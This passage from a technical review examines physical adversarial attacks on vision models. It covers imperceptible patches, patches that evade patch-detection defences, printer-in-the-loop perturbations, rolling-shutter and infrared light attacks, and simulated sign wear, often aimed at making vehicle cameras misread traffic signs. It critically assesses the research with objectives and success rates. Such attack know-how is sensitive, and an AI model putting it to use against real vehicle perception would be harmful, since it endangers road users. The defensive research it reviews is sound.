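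The table gives targeted success rates for two of the four networks tested, along with two measures of similarity between the patch and the pixels it replaced. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS compares how a neural network represents the two pictures, and is 0 when they are identical.

| Attack | ResNet-50: success, SSIM, LPIPS | Swin Transformer Base: success, SSIM, LPIPS |
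|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch (2017) | 99.1%, 0.01, 0.74 | 97.9%, 0.003, 0.77 |
| LaVAN, another visible patch | 100%, 0.01, 0.78 | 100%, 0.004, 0.78 |
| GDPA, a partly transparent patch | 93.7%, 0.35, 0.57 | 85.1%, 0.36, 0.54 |
| Patch with a norm bound of 16 | 97.8%, 0.79, 0.24 | 70.5%, 0.80, 0.20 |
| IAP | 99.5%, 0.94, 0.12 | 99.4%, 0.97, 0.07 |

IAP's advantage over the visible patches is unsurprising, because those patches were not designed to blend in. The norm-bounded patch is a better comparison. It was more visible than IAP on both measures and much less successful against Swin Transformer Base. In a face-recognition task, IAP made the networks predict the chosen identity in 94.5% to 99.4% of images, depending on the network.

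Similarity scores are only a stand-in for human judgement, so Dutta and Zhang also asked 28 people to identify altered images. All had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one altered by either IAP (ten pairs) or the norm-bounded attack (ten pairs). For each pair, they could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither had been altered.

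Participants picked out the altered image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the norm-bounded pairs. They compared the images side by side and knew what to look for, so the 4.2% rate is strong evidence that the IAP changes in these image files were imperceptible. The norm-bounded result shows that a small limit on the size of changes does not guarantee that a patch will be hard to see. Participants nearly always noticed changes limited to 16 steps out of 255 when the attack had to fit inside one square.

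### Which part does the hiding

Further tests on Swin Transformer Base suggest that the sensitivity-weighted term in the loss contributes little. Raising its weight $w_3$ from 0 to 7 improved SSIM only from 0.943 to 0.946, and larger weights did not help. The update rule mattered far more. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimiser, the targeted success rate rose from 99.4% to 100%, but SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.13.

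That comparison removes both the colour constraint and the larger steps in textured areas, so it can't show how much the sensitivity map helps to hide the patch. The numerical tests don't isolate the placement step either.

A larger patch was both more effective and harder to see. When the patch covered 2% of the image, IAP had a targeted success rate of 72.2% and an SSIM of 0.64 inside the patch. At 14%, the success rate was 99.4% and the SSIM was 0.97. A large patch can spread the necessary change over more pixels, so each changes less. The usual advice for visible stickers is the opposite, because a smaller sticker draws less attention.

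When the patch size is fixed, a stronger attack is again more visible. With a patch covering 6% of the image, extending the optimisation from 500 steps to 3,500 raised the success rate from 86.0% to 98.6% but lowered SSIM from 0.87 to 0.83.

### Defences that look for a patch

Brown and colleagues thought their toaster sticker worked because it stood out more than any real object. Many defences rely on patches standing out. They search for a suspicious region, remove or repair it, and classify the resulting image. Dutta and Zhang ran six such defences on images they had already altered to mislead ResNet-50. The figures are the share of images that still got the target label after the defence.

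| Defence | How it looks for the patch | Adversarial Patch (2017) | Norm-bounded patch | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | unusually high information content | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | regions that dominate the prediction | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | a network trained to outline patches | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| DW | a saliency map | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | a diffusion model guided by text | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
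| DiffPAD | enlarging the image and thresholding | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

Three of the defences, Jujutsu, DIFFender and DiffPAD, also let through over 90% of the norm-bounded patches, which people could easily see. A patch therefore doesn't need to be invisible to evade them. SAC, the exception, stopped most of the norm-bounded patches but none of the IAP ones.

The attack didn't take the defences into account, so an attacker who did might get even more images past Jedi, the most effective of the six defences against IAP. But all six were built to find visible patches. The test left out defences that clean the whole image, such as the purifiers attacked with EOT, which don't need to locate the patch.

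Dutta and Zhang also checked whether the model's importance map peaked on the patch. On average over the four networks, the peak lay outside the patch in 70% of altered images. On ResNet-50, the network used in the defence tests, the figure was 54%. A patch can evidently change the label without containing the peak, so a defence that examines only the peak will often miss the patch.

### A printed patch is a different patch

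Dutta and Zhang report a 70% success rate for printed patches that were not specifically adapted to the physical world. These patches were different from the invisible ones in the study with observers. The optimisation started from a picture of a sticker instead of the object's own pixels, as in the work on scrawls, and any wrong label counted as a success. During training, the researchers moved the patch at random among four promising places to make it less dependent on its position.

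Dutta and Zhang tested five kinds of object, with five photographs of each from varying viewpoints. With 25 photographs, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. They give no error rate for the same objects with an ordinary sticker, which might have caused some mistakes by itself. The experiment suggests that the optimisation can produce a working printed sticker, but it doesn't show whether an imperceptible patch survives printing. They write that physical settings require further adaptation.

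### When the texture blurs away

Changes placed with a sensitivity map may not survive an increase in distance, because the map directs them towards fine texture, which a camera loses first as it moves away. Suppose a surface is a fine chequerboard whose pixels alternate between 0.3 and 0.7. Its standard deviation is about 0.20, so the 2018 formula gives it the same low sensitivity as the textured pixel in the earlier example. The attacker raises the dark squares to 0.4 and lowers the light ones to 0.6. From twice the distance, each camera pixel averages a block of four squares and records 0.5, with or without the attack.

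The attacker could instead raise every square in one region by 0.05. Averaging preserves this change but removes the texture that hid it. If a person at that distance can't make out the squares either, they see a region of 0.55 on a plain background of 0.50. A sensitivity map computed from close up therefore doesn't correctly predict what this person can notice.

EOT, which rewards changes that work across the sampled distances, therefore favours broad patterns over fine ones. This only partly conflicts with using a sensitivity map, which shows where to make a change but not how fine it must be. Coarse texture such as leaves or peeling paint can hide a broad pattern from further away. An attacker could also recompute the map for each sampled view and penalise the average visibility, much as the turtle's designers did with LAB colour differences. Luo and colleagues, like Dutta and Zhang, computed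 the map from only a single view.

Printing is another reason to make a patch smooth. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* recommends that colours in a printable patch change gradually, as they do in natural images, so that the patch tolerates printing errors. IAP's patches don't fit this recommendation because they contain isolated bright and dark pixels. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* instead keeps printed changes within a small norm bound.

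### Small changes with blur in the loop

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) provide the most useful physical evidence in *Natural AE*, although they didn't use a sensitivity map. They combined EOT with limits on visibility and used printed stop signs to attack detectors. To simulate distance, they shrank the sign and then blurred it, with more blur for smaller signs. A pattern that depends on fine detail therefore fails during optimisation as well as in front of the camera. They also varied the angle, brightness, contrast and noise, and pasted the sign onto random backgrounds.

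With $q$ for the masked perturbation $M \cdot \delta$, their objective is

$$\min_{\delta, M} \; -L_f(x + q, \, y) + \gamma \, RPS(q) + \alpha \|q\|_p + \beta \|M\|_p,$$

where $L_f$ is the detector's average loss over the simulated views. In RP2, the mask $M$ was a fixed grid of zeros and ones. Here it can take any value in between, and the optimiser adjusts it together with the perturbation $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.4 at some pixel and the mask is 0.5, the sign changes by 0.2 there. The penalty on $M$ discourages changes over a large area. The mask starts at 0 on the white letters and border, where changes are easiest to notice, and at 1 on the red background.

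The real-world perturbation score (RPS) compares the perturbation with marks on real stop signs, such as graffiti and stickers:

$$RPS(\delta) = \sum_{p' \in \delta} \min_{p \in P_{real}} \|p' - p\|_2.$$

$P_{real}$ is a set of pixel values taken from photographs of such marks. The RPS measures how far each pixel of the perturbation is from the nearest value in the set. Like the non-printability score, it is calculated one pixel at a time, so a pattern with the colours of dirt but not its shape would still score well.

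Xue and colleagues printed their signs on A3 photographic paper and photographed them from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors, at distances of 1 to 5 metres and up to 60° from straight on. They did the same with patterns made by two earlier methods, each in a weaker and a stronger version. The size in the table is the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation, and any wrong label or missed detection counts as a successful attack.

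| Sign | Size of the change | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalAE 1, against Faster R-CNN | 35,266 | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| NaturalAE 2, against Faster R-CNN | 29,362 | 57.8% | 80.0% |
| NaturalAE 3, against YOLO v2 | 39,866 | 71.1% | 82.2% |
| Lu, Sibai and Fabry, weaker | 65,801 | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Lu, Sibai and Fabry, stronger | 95,381 | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, weaker | 53,989 | 42.2% | 55.6% |
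| Chen and colleagues, stronger | 65,736 | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Both detectors recognised the unaltered sign from every position, so ordinary detection errors can't explain these rates.

For each of the two earlier methods, a larger change worked better both indoors and outdoors. Across methods, however, the size of the change did not reliably predict how well it worked. All three NaturalAE signs worked better than the weaker version of each earlier method with a much smaller change, so an attacker can sometimes gain robustness without making the change more visible. The most effective pattern was the stronger version by Chen and colleagues, which changed the sign about twice as much as the NaturalAE patterns.

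The smallest perturbation, NaturalAE 2, did much worse indoors than outdoors. Xue and colleagues think the camera couldn't capture such faint changes in dim light. This fits the idea that a hidden change can't lose much contrast and still work, but the comparison with NaturalAE 1 doesn't isolate the cause, because that sign had both a larger perturbation and a different range of simulated lighting, which the researchers say suited it to dark conditions.

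NaturalAE shows that fairly small changes can survive a simulated loss of detail and then a real camera, but it is weaker evidence about sensitivity maps. The researchers tested the effect of simulated angles, lighting and noise one at a time. They did not test simulated distance this way, because earlier work had already shown its value. They also report a single success rate for all distances, which were at most 5 metres. They measured naturalness with the $L_2$ norm, which Luo and colleagues had rejected because it treats every pixel alike, and they ran no tests with human observers.

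The signs' success also depended heavily on the detector. The two signs made against Faster R-CNN caused an error in YOLO v2 in at most 6.7% of photographs, and the one made against YOLO v2 caused an error in Faster R-CNN Inception v2 in at most 2.2%. Error rates were higher on a third detector, SSD MobileNet, at 31% to 78%.

### Hiding where drivers don't look

A change can also escape notice if it is placed where people don't look. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an inherent trade-off between a patch's effectiveness and its stealth, because the most effective patches tend to cover the numbers, arrows or letters that drivers read. They moved the patch to the rim of the sign and trained it to match the sign's colours, texture and image frequencies.

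Under IAP's sensitivity map, straight edges would be a poor place for changes, because people easily notice changes there when they compare two pictures. Ji and colleagues assume that a driver glances at the middle of the sign and has no clean copy beside it. Their patch may therefore be inconspicuous on the road even if it would fail the side-by-side test that IAP passed.

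## Small perturbations on paper: putting the printer and camera in the optimisation

An attacker can keep every change small instead of placing a patch where drivers don't look, but printing errors easily swamp small changes. The colour errors in Sharif and colleagues' printed eyeglass frames, for example, were several times the size of a change too small for people to see. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (November 2024), Weilin Xu and colleagues, most of them at Intel, blame the visible patterns of earlier attacks on crude models of printing and photography. They put the real printer and camera inside the optimisation instead.

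### Passing a gradient through a photograph

Write $x$ for the original image, $d$ for the perturbation and $g(x + d)$ for the photograph of the print, cropped and resized for the model. If $f$ is the model's loss, the attacker needs to know how $f(g(x + d))$ changes with $d$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_d f(g(x + d)) = J_g^\top \, \nabla f(g(x + d)).$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ on the right is easy to compute, because the attacker has the photograph and the model. The matrix $J_g$ records how each pixel of the photograph responds to each pixel of the file, and no software can compute it for a real printer and phone. Measuring it by changing one value at a time would take over 150,000 printouts for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

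The straight-through estimator avoids this by treating $J_g$ as the identity matrix, as if printing and photographing changed nothing. To see what this assumes, let $C$ be everything that the printer and camera did to the picture:

$$C = g(x + d) - (x + d).$$

The loss on the photograph is then exactly $f(x + d + C)$. The attacker measures $C$ from the photograph but holds it constant when computing the gradient, which gives

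$$\nabla_d f(x + d + C) \approx \nabla f(x + d + C).$$

So the attacker computes the gradient at the photograph and applies it to the file, pixel by pixel. The next step needs a new print and a new photograph, which give a new $C$.

Suppose a pixel is 0.50 in the file and 0.42 in the photograph, so that $C = -0.08$. The attacker raises the pixel to 0.52 and expects 0.44 in the next photograph. If the printer and camera lose a fifth of the contrast, the result is 0.436. The estimate was 0.004 too high, and the attacker uses the new photograph to correct it.

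Athalye and colleagues used this estimator in 2018 against defences that clean an image before classifying it. It is a special case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), their technique for attacking defences with no usable gradient. When they used the approximation for the model's output as well as for the gradient, their attacks became many times weaker or useless. This is a good reason to photograph real prints instead of relying on a simulated printer. They also warn that BPDA often needs more steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. Extra steps are easy to run in software, but here each one requires another printout.

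### When the approximation breaks

The estimator relies on each pixel of the photograph depending mainly on the same pixel of the file. The earlier two-pixel example shows what happens when this isn't true. The attacker wants to raise the score $3a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to the two pixels in the photograph. The gradient is $(3, -1)$, so the attacker changes the file by $(0.03, -0.01)$.

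| What the camera does | Change in the photograph | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pixels aligned | (0.03, −0.01) | +0.10 |
| Averages the two pixels | (0.01, 0.01) | +0.02 |
| Swaps the two pixels | (−0.01, 0.03) | −0.06 |

Blur slows the attack, but misalignment can move it in the wrong direction. A new photograph would show that the score had fallen, but it would produce the same gradient, so the next step would also be wrong. Xu's team acknowledges this weakness in the method. Fine patterns are the most vulnerable, because a shift of one pixel can put an increase where there should be a decrease.

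The estimator tolerates errors of colour and brightness much better. A large $C$ does no harm, even if it is many times the size of $d$, as long as it barely changes when $d$ changes slightly.

### Six images and 113 printouts

The print test used six images, one printer and one phone. It took 113 printouts, about 19 per image. The perturbation could cover the whole picture, but no pixel value could change by more than 4/255, a quarter of the largest bound in the 2016 print experiment. The researchers compared their method with ordinary iterative attacks, which optimise the image file without accounting for the printer or camera.

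| Photographed prints | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 of 6 |
| Ordinary iterative attacks, bound of 4/255 | 3 of 6 |
| Straight-through estimator, bound of 4/255 | 0 of 6 |

The classifier got five of the unaltered prints right and none of the six final ones, so the perturbations probably did cause errors. The evidence that the estimator helped is weaker, because the two kinds of attack differ on only three images. If they were equally good, all three differences would still favour the new method one time in eight. The true accuracy on the final prints could also be above zero, since a classifier that was right on 39% of such prints would get all six wrong about one time in twenty.

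Small samples are a common problem in this field because physical tests take work. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed decals seen from almost directly overhead, is unusually open about this. The attack's rate was 0.121 in simulation, and the physical test could only put an upper bound of 0.133 on the real rate. The two figures are compatible, and the paper concludes that its physical sample was too small to reveal any digital-to-physical gap.

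### A patch in a driving simulator

Xu's team also attacked object detectors in the driving simulator CARLA, this time changing only a patch. The basic estimator doesn't fit this case because a patch fills only part of the frame and may lie at an angle to the camera, so a pixel in the picture and the patch pixel it shows have different positions. The team therefore extended the estimator with differentiable rendering, which traces each pixel of the picture back to the patch. The renderer supplies the geometry, much as the matrix $M$ did for the turtle, and the full simulator supplies the picture on which the attacker measures the loss.

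The result is an AP50 score, a version of the average precision (AP) used in the tests on patterned vehicles. The "50" means that a box has to pass the usual 50% overlap test. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 3 pixels, share 70 of the 130 pixels they cover together, or 54%, so the detection counts. A shift of 4 pixels reduces the overlap to 60 out of 140, or 43%, which is too little.

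To compute the AP, the evaluator ranks the detections by confidence and notes the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) each time the detector finds another true object. The AP is the average of these values over all the true objects, with 0 for each one missed. Suppose a scene has three cars. The most confident detection is correct, the second is a false alarm, the third is correct, and the detector misses the last car. The precision is 1 at the first car and 2/3 at the second, so the AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.56.

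Patches whose values could change by at most 8/255 reduced AP50 from 43.29% to 4.22%. Earlier attacks on vehicles in the same simulator generally used bold patterns with no such limit. This experiment used no printer or physical camera, so it shows that the estimator works with a complicated renderer, but not whether such a faint patch would work on a real object.

### Why visible patterns may still be needed

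The claim about crude models is partly convincing. The ordinary attacks and the new one had the same perturbation bound, and only the one that used real photographs misled the classifier every time. The 2016 experiment had already shown that iterative attacks lose much of their effect in print if they aren't adapted to printing.

But earlier attacks also had to work from many positions, which requires larger changes even when the attacker has a perfect model of the camera. The print test was easier because it covered a narrow range of views. Xu's team left combining their method with EOT to future work.

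A change of distance is probably the hardest condition to add, because it blurs fine patterns. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) groups the patch's pixels into larger areas of similar colour and adjusts their boundaries during the optimisation. Larger areas survive the blurring better, but people can also make them out from further away.

The measured $C$ is also specific to one printer, one phone and one set of lighting conditions. An attacker can choose the printer but not the camera in someone else's car. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that earlier work on in-camera processing found that differences between cameras can strongly affect how stable an attack is. The Intel experiment used only one phone, so it didn't test this.

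In principle, combining the estimator with EOT would not require many more prints. The attacker could photograph each print from several positions, align the photographs with the file, and average the gradients. Ten positions would require ten times as many photographs. The alignment would have to be very accurate, though, and the bound would probably have to rise.

Another option is to learn the printer's and camera's behaviour once and then simulate it. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, does this for colour. It uses a photograph of a printed board of reference colours to train a small neural network that predicts the photographed colour from the requested one. The attacker can compute gradients through this network, so they don't need a new print at every optimisation step. But the simulation leaves out errors that the colour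 board doesn't capture, such as glare or blur.

### Light that flickers too fast to see

A printed change has to be strong enough for the camera to record but faint enough that people don't notice it, which is difficult because the camera and the eye receive much the same light. Some attackers avoid this conflict by using light that a camera records but people can't see, so they can make the perturbation as strong as their equipment allows.

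Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row of the picture slightly later than the row above. If a lamp changes colour many times while the camera takes one picture, the rows record different colours and the photograph has stripes. A person sees only the average colour, because the eye can't follow flicker above roughly 50 to 90 changes per second.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used these stripes for targeted attacks. In their model, row $y$ of the picture is

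$$I(y) = I_{amb} + m(y + \delta) \, I_{sig}, \qquad m(y) = \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T s(t_y + u) \, du.$$

Here $I_{amb}$ is the picture in ordinary light and $I_{sig}$ is the picture in the attacker's light alone, at full strength. The signal $s$ is the lamp's brightness over time, $t_y$ is when row $y$ starts its exposure, and $T$ is the exposure length, so $m(y)$ is the lamp's average brightness while the camera exposes that row. The offset $\delta$ accounts for the attacker not knowing when the camera will take the picture, which means the stripes can land anywhere.

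Sayles and colleagues had a formula for the whole process, so they could compute its gradient without a straight-through estimator. They used EOT over viewpoint, offset and colour errors. They set no norm bound because they considered the flicker invisible by design.

Lighting was the exception. EOT did not converge when they included widely varying ambient light, so they had to prepare separate signals for different light levels and exposure times and switch between them as needed. A sticker can't change in this way, and Sun and colleagues claimed the same advantage for their adaptive beam.

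In the physical tests, a classifier trained on ImageNet labelled a coffee mug as "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from varying camera positions at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. With a signal made for an exposure of 1/750 of a second, the attack produced the target label in 72% of 194 photographs. Without the attack, the classifier labelled the objects correctly in all the comparison photographs.

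Longer exposures blur the stripes. The phone in these tests read a new row about every 10 microseconds, so at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, each row averages the signal over the time taken to read about 50 of the picture's 3,024 rows. At 1/250 of a second, this rises to 400 rows, and the attack failed at longer exposures. Cameras need long exposures in dim light, while bright surroundings drown out the lamp, so the attack needs both a strong lamp and a short exposure. A global shutter, which exposes every row at once, would remove the stripes.

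The attacker also can't choose just any wrong label. Stripes are a crude pattern, so Sayles and colleagues had to pick target labels that the classifier already tended toward. Even then, the success rate in simulation ranged from 99% (a mug classified as perfume) to 35% (a rifle classified as binoculars).

A moving car's camera records a series of frames, and the stripes can shift between them. If the signal repeats every 31 milliseconds and the camera starts a new frame every 33, the stripes move by 2 milliseconds' worth of rows in each frame, or 200 rows on a sensor like the phone's. The label may then change from frame to frame, which a car could treat as a fault. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, matched the lamp's timing to the camera's and tracked the car, so that the stripes stayed in place on the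 sign as it grew in the picture. Their system produced a stable wrong label in up to 94% of frames. To choose the label, they also needed a sensor attached to the wiring of the victim's camera, which few attackers would have access to. With that sensor, the best result rose to 97%.

### Light beyond the visible range

Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, whose wavelength is slightly too long for people to see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks it, but Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, say car makers often leave the filter out to save money and because infrared light helps a camera at night. Their attack shines an infrared lamp through a printed film, which casts a pattern of lit and unlit squares onto a traffic sign.

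They modelled the lamp's effect on colour channel $c$ as

$$IR_c = VIS_c + \rho_c \, VIS_r,$$

where $VIS_c$ is the channel's value in ordinary light, $VIS_r$ is the red value, and $\rho_c$ comes from measurements. If a pixel has a red value of 100 and $\rho_r$ is 0.5, the lamp raises its red value to 150. The factor shrinks as the surroundings get brighter, because the lamp's output is fixed.

Zimmer and colleagues also used EOT, but without gradients, because they assumed a black-box attacker who sees only the model's output probabilities. Their algorithm moves some of the squares at random and keeps the new arrangement if it lowers the average loss over simulated conditions. These conditions included slants of up to 35°, rotations of up to 6°, brightness changes of up to 20%, small errors in aiming the pattern, motion blur, and variation in $\rho_c$. They kept the ranges modest because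 overly complex transformations made it hard to find a working pattern.

They tested ten patterns for each goal outdoors with a fixed camera, then filmed signs from a car. To meet any of the first three goals in the table, a pattern must produce a specific wrong label.

| Goal | Fixed camera | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
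| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The percentages for the car are shares of video frames, so they represent fewer independent tests than they seem to, as in the car-park test of the altered stop signs. Even so, these tests are stronger physical evidence than the six prints, because they used a moving camera and several goals. The patterns also transferred to a second camera, where nine out of ten worked in an indoor test.

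Daylight is the attack's main limitation. The outdoor tests took place with about 1,000 lux of light falling on the sign, and direct sunlight can be many times brighter. In simulation, the success rate for getting a German speed limit sign misread as a lower limit fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000. Car headlights made no significant difference, because regulations restrict how much of their light reaches the height of a sign.

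An infrared filter would stop the attack completely but worsen the camera's night vision. Zimmer and colleagues propose a software defence instead. The squares add many edges to a sign, so the defence counts the separate shapes that a segmentation model finds in the picture and rejects the sign if there are too many. With a fixed camera, this lowered the attack's success rate to about 2% without rejecting any of the 54 unaltered pictures. From a moving car, 25.3% of the attacks still succeeded. They chose the limit on the number of shapes using the same pictures they tested it on, and set it at 22 for the fixed camera and 9 for the car. A car that uses one limit for signs both near and far would probably do worse.

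## Simulated wear on road signs: measuring success against visibility

Lamps hide an attack only while someone keeps them running near the sign. An attack that looks like ordinary wear needs no such equipment, and people are used to rust, faded paint and dirt. Eykholt and colleagues similarly made stickers that looked like graffiti. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to add realistic damage to pictures of signs, then searched for damage that makes a classifier misclassify the sign. They measured how the success of this attack, called AdvWT, changes as the damage gets worse.

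### Learning what damage looks like

The researchers collected 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. They had no before-and-after pairs, so they used StarGAN-v2, a GAN that learns to change the style of a picture while keeping its content. The generator $G$ takes a picture $x$ and a style code $s$, a list of numbers that describes the damage, and produces a picture of the sign with that damage, $G(x, s)$. An encoder $E$ estimates the style code from a picture.

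Training combines seven losses. One comes from a discriminator, which pushes the damage to look like damage in real photographs. Three others, each averaged over many pictures and codes, are

$$L_{sty} = \|s - E(G(x, s))\|_1, \quad L_{ds} = -\|G(x, s_1) - G(x, s_2)\|_1, \quad L_{cyc} = \|x - G(G(x, s), E(x))\|_1.$$

The first is low when the encoder can recover the requested damage from the finished picture. The second rewards the generator for turning different codes into different damage, since otherwise it might put the same patch of rust on every sign. The third compares a sign with a copy that has been damaged and then repaired using the original's own code, which discourages the generator from losing the number or symbol. The remaining three preserve the sign's content, keep the codes for clean and damaged signs apart, and keep the codes close to a normal distribution so that randomly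 drawn codes also produce plausible damage.

### Searching for damage that misleads

The attacker needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The search starts from a random damage code, and at each step it draws 30 new codes from the range

$$s - \alpha|s| \;\le\; s' \;\le\; s + \alpha|s|,$$

which applies to each number in the code separately. The attacker generates a sign from each code and classifies it. If the label changes for any of them, the search ends. Otherwise it moves to the code that lowered the classifier's confidence most and widens the range. The strength $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 1.5 in 15 steps, so these steps produce at most 450 signs. A value of 0.8 in the code can move between 0.72 and 0.88 at the lowest strength, and between −0.4 and 2 at the highest.

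The search tests each code on a single picture, without EOT or a simulated camera, and relies on the damage being naturally robust. Irshad and colleagues show two altered speed-limit signs that the classifier still misread after software added blur, fog, snow and changes of brightness.

### Reading the curve

To measure how far a damaged sign departs from the clean one, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), as Dutta and Zhang did for IAP. For matching small windows $x$ and $y$ in two pictures, it is

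$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x \mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the score for a whole picture is the average over its windows. Fading that halves the contrast but leaves the average brightness alone gives about 0.8. Dirt that replaces the pattern in a window with an unrelated one of equal brightness and contrast gives a score near 0.

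As $\alpha$ increased, AdvWT's success rate rose and SSIM fell. Irshad and colleagues, who counted any wrong label as a success, set the maximum strength at the point where the attack succeeded on about 98% of the test images.

Part of this curve follows from the search procedure, which stops at the first success. A higher limit on $\alpha$ allows more attempts on the signs that the classifier still reads correctly, without changing the results for those it already misreads. The loss of similarity for each extra success is more informative. This loss may be greatest for the last few percentage points of success, since they come from the signs that need the heaviest damage, but an average SSIM mixes these with signs that needed very little.

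A single point on the curve also makes a poor basis for comparing attacks. Suppose two attacks have these success rates at three levels of similarity:

| SSIM | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 65% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 85% |

B is the stronger attack whenever the damage has to stay light, but A would seem far better, at 98% against 65%, if A's designers reported only the last row and B's only the first. Irshad and colleagues give no curve of success against visibility for the rival attacks.

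Across eight classifiers and two sets of signs, success ranged from 83.8% to 99.7%, and only the two results for ResNet-18 were above 96%, so the 98% figure doesn't apply to every classifier. It is also somewhat optimistic for new signs, because the strength was chosen on the test images.

### What the raters saw

Irshad and colleagues asked 32 people to rate how realistic the signs looked, from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Each person rated ten groups of pictures. The success rates in the table are averages over the eight classifiers.

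| Picture | Wrong label, first set | Wrong label, second set | Realism rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 9.6% | 3.8% | 4.17 |
| AdvWT | 91.4% | 93.3% | 3.66 |
| Reflected light | 86.5% | 85.4% | not rated |
| Shadow | 81.4% | 73.5% | 1.66 |
| Laser beam | 70.1% | 59.7% | 2.17 |

AdvWT looked much more realistic than the shadow and the laser beam and was also more successful. The study left out reflected light, AdvWT's closest rival. Raters scored the simulated damage half a point below the real signs, although Irshad and colleagues call it "visually indistinguishable" from real deterioration. Their statistical test shows only that the four kinds of picture didn't all get similar ratings, which the low scores for the shadow and laser could explain by themselves.

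A rater can see heavy rust on a sign and still give it a 5, so a high rating doesn't mean that the damage is imperceptible. A heavily rusted sign stays in place only until a road authority decides that it is too worn to keep.

For the physical test, the researchers printed a clean and an altered "50" sign and photographed both with a phone, indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. They show examples in which the classifier misread the altered sign, but they give no success rate. The damage was printed, and real rust and peeling paint reflect light differently from ink on paper. Weathering isn't optimized to mislead a classifier, so an attacker would have to print or paint the pattern, though Irshad and colleagues present wear as something that builds up by itself.

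Ordinary damage causes far fewer errors than the attack. A classifier without special training correctly identified 90.1% of real damaged signs. Training it with common distortions such as blur and noise raised this to 93.4%, and training it with AdvWT's simulated damage raised it to 95.4%. The same kind of training only partly protected against the attack. ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked signs rose from 4.6% to 50.7% on the first set and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the second, with no loss on clean signs.

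### A ring around the sign

Ji and colleagues, who moved the patch to the sign's rim, control its visibility through its position, width and colour. Their ring is 4% as wide as the picture, or about 5 pixels in a picture of 128 by 128. A generator network produces the pattern by minimising

$$L = L_{adv} + \lambda_1 L_{colour} + g(\Delta E) \, \lambda_2 L_{texture}, \qquad g(\Delta E) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(12 - \Delta E)}}.$$

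$L_{adv}$ is the classifier's raw score for the correct label, averaged over four random views, as in EOT. The views include rotations of up to 15° and changes of up to 10% in size and contrast and up to 20% in brightness. $L_{colour}$ penalises extreme or vivid colours and a large colour difference $\Delta E$, which is the distance in LAB space between the average colours of the ring and its background. $L_{texture}$ compares the textures and image frequencies of the ring and its background, and adds total variation to keep the pattern smooth.

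The factor $g$ keeps the texture penalty small until the colours nearly match, on the reasoning that people notice a colour mismatch before a texture mismatch. It rises from about 0.02 at a colour difference of 13, where texture hardly counts, to 0.98 at a difference of 11.

Ji and colleagues say they chose a lenient threshold, 12, to keep the attack effective. On the scale they cite, differences between 10 and 49 are clearly noticeable. $\Delta E$ also misses variation within the ring because it compares averages. A ring with equal numbers of pixels that are too light and too dark can have a difference of zero, and only the texture terms would penalise it.

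In software, the best success rates during training ranged from 80.1% to 92.0% across four classifiers, counting any error as a success. A wider ring worked better but covered more of the sign, so the researchers chose 4% after looking at sample images. A different choice would have changed the headline result, as with AdvWT's strength.

Ji and colleagues then printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and at 15° to either side. The classifier used in the optimisation misread 78.3% of the cropped photographs, and three other classifiers misread 43.3% to 51.7%. All four had recognised the matching clean signs. But they printed examples that had transferred especially well in software, so the 78.3% is closer to the rate at which successful examples survive printing and photography than to the success rate of the whole attack. Success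 fell with distance. If the printed sign filled the width of the page, photographing it from 1.5 metres is equivalent to photographing a real sign 75 centimetres across from a little over 5 metres.

### Features that survive the camera

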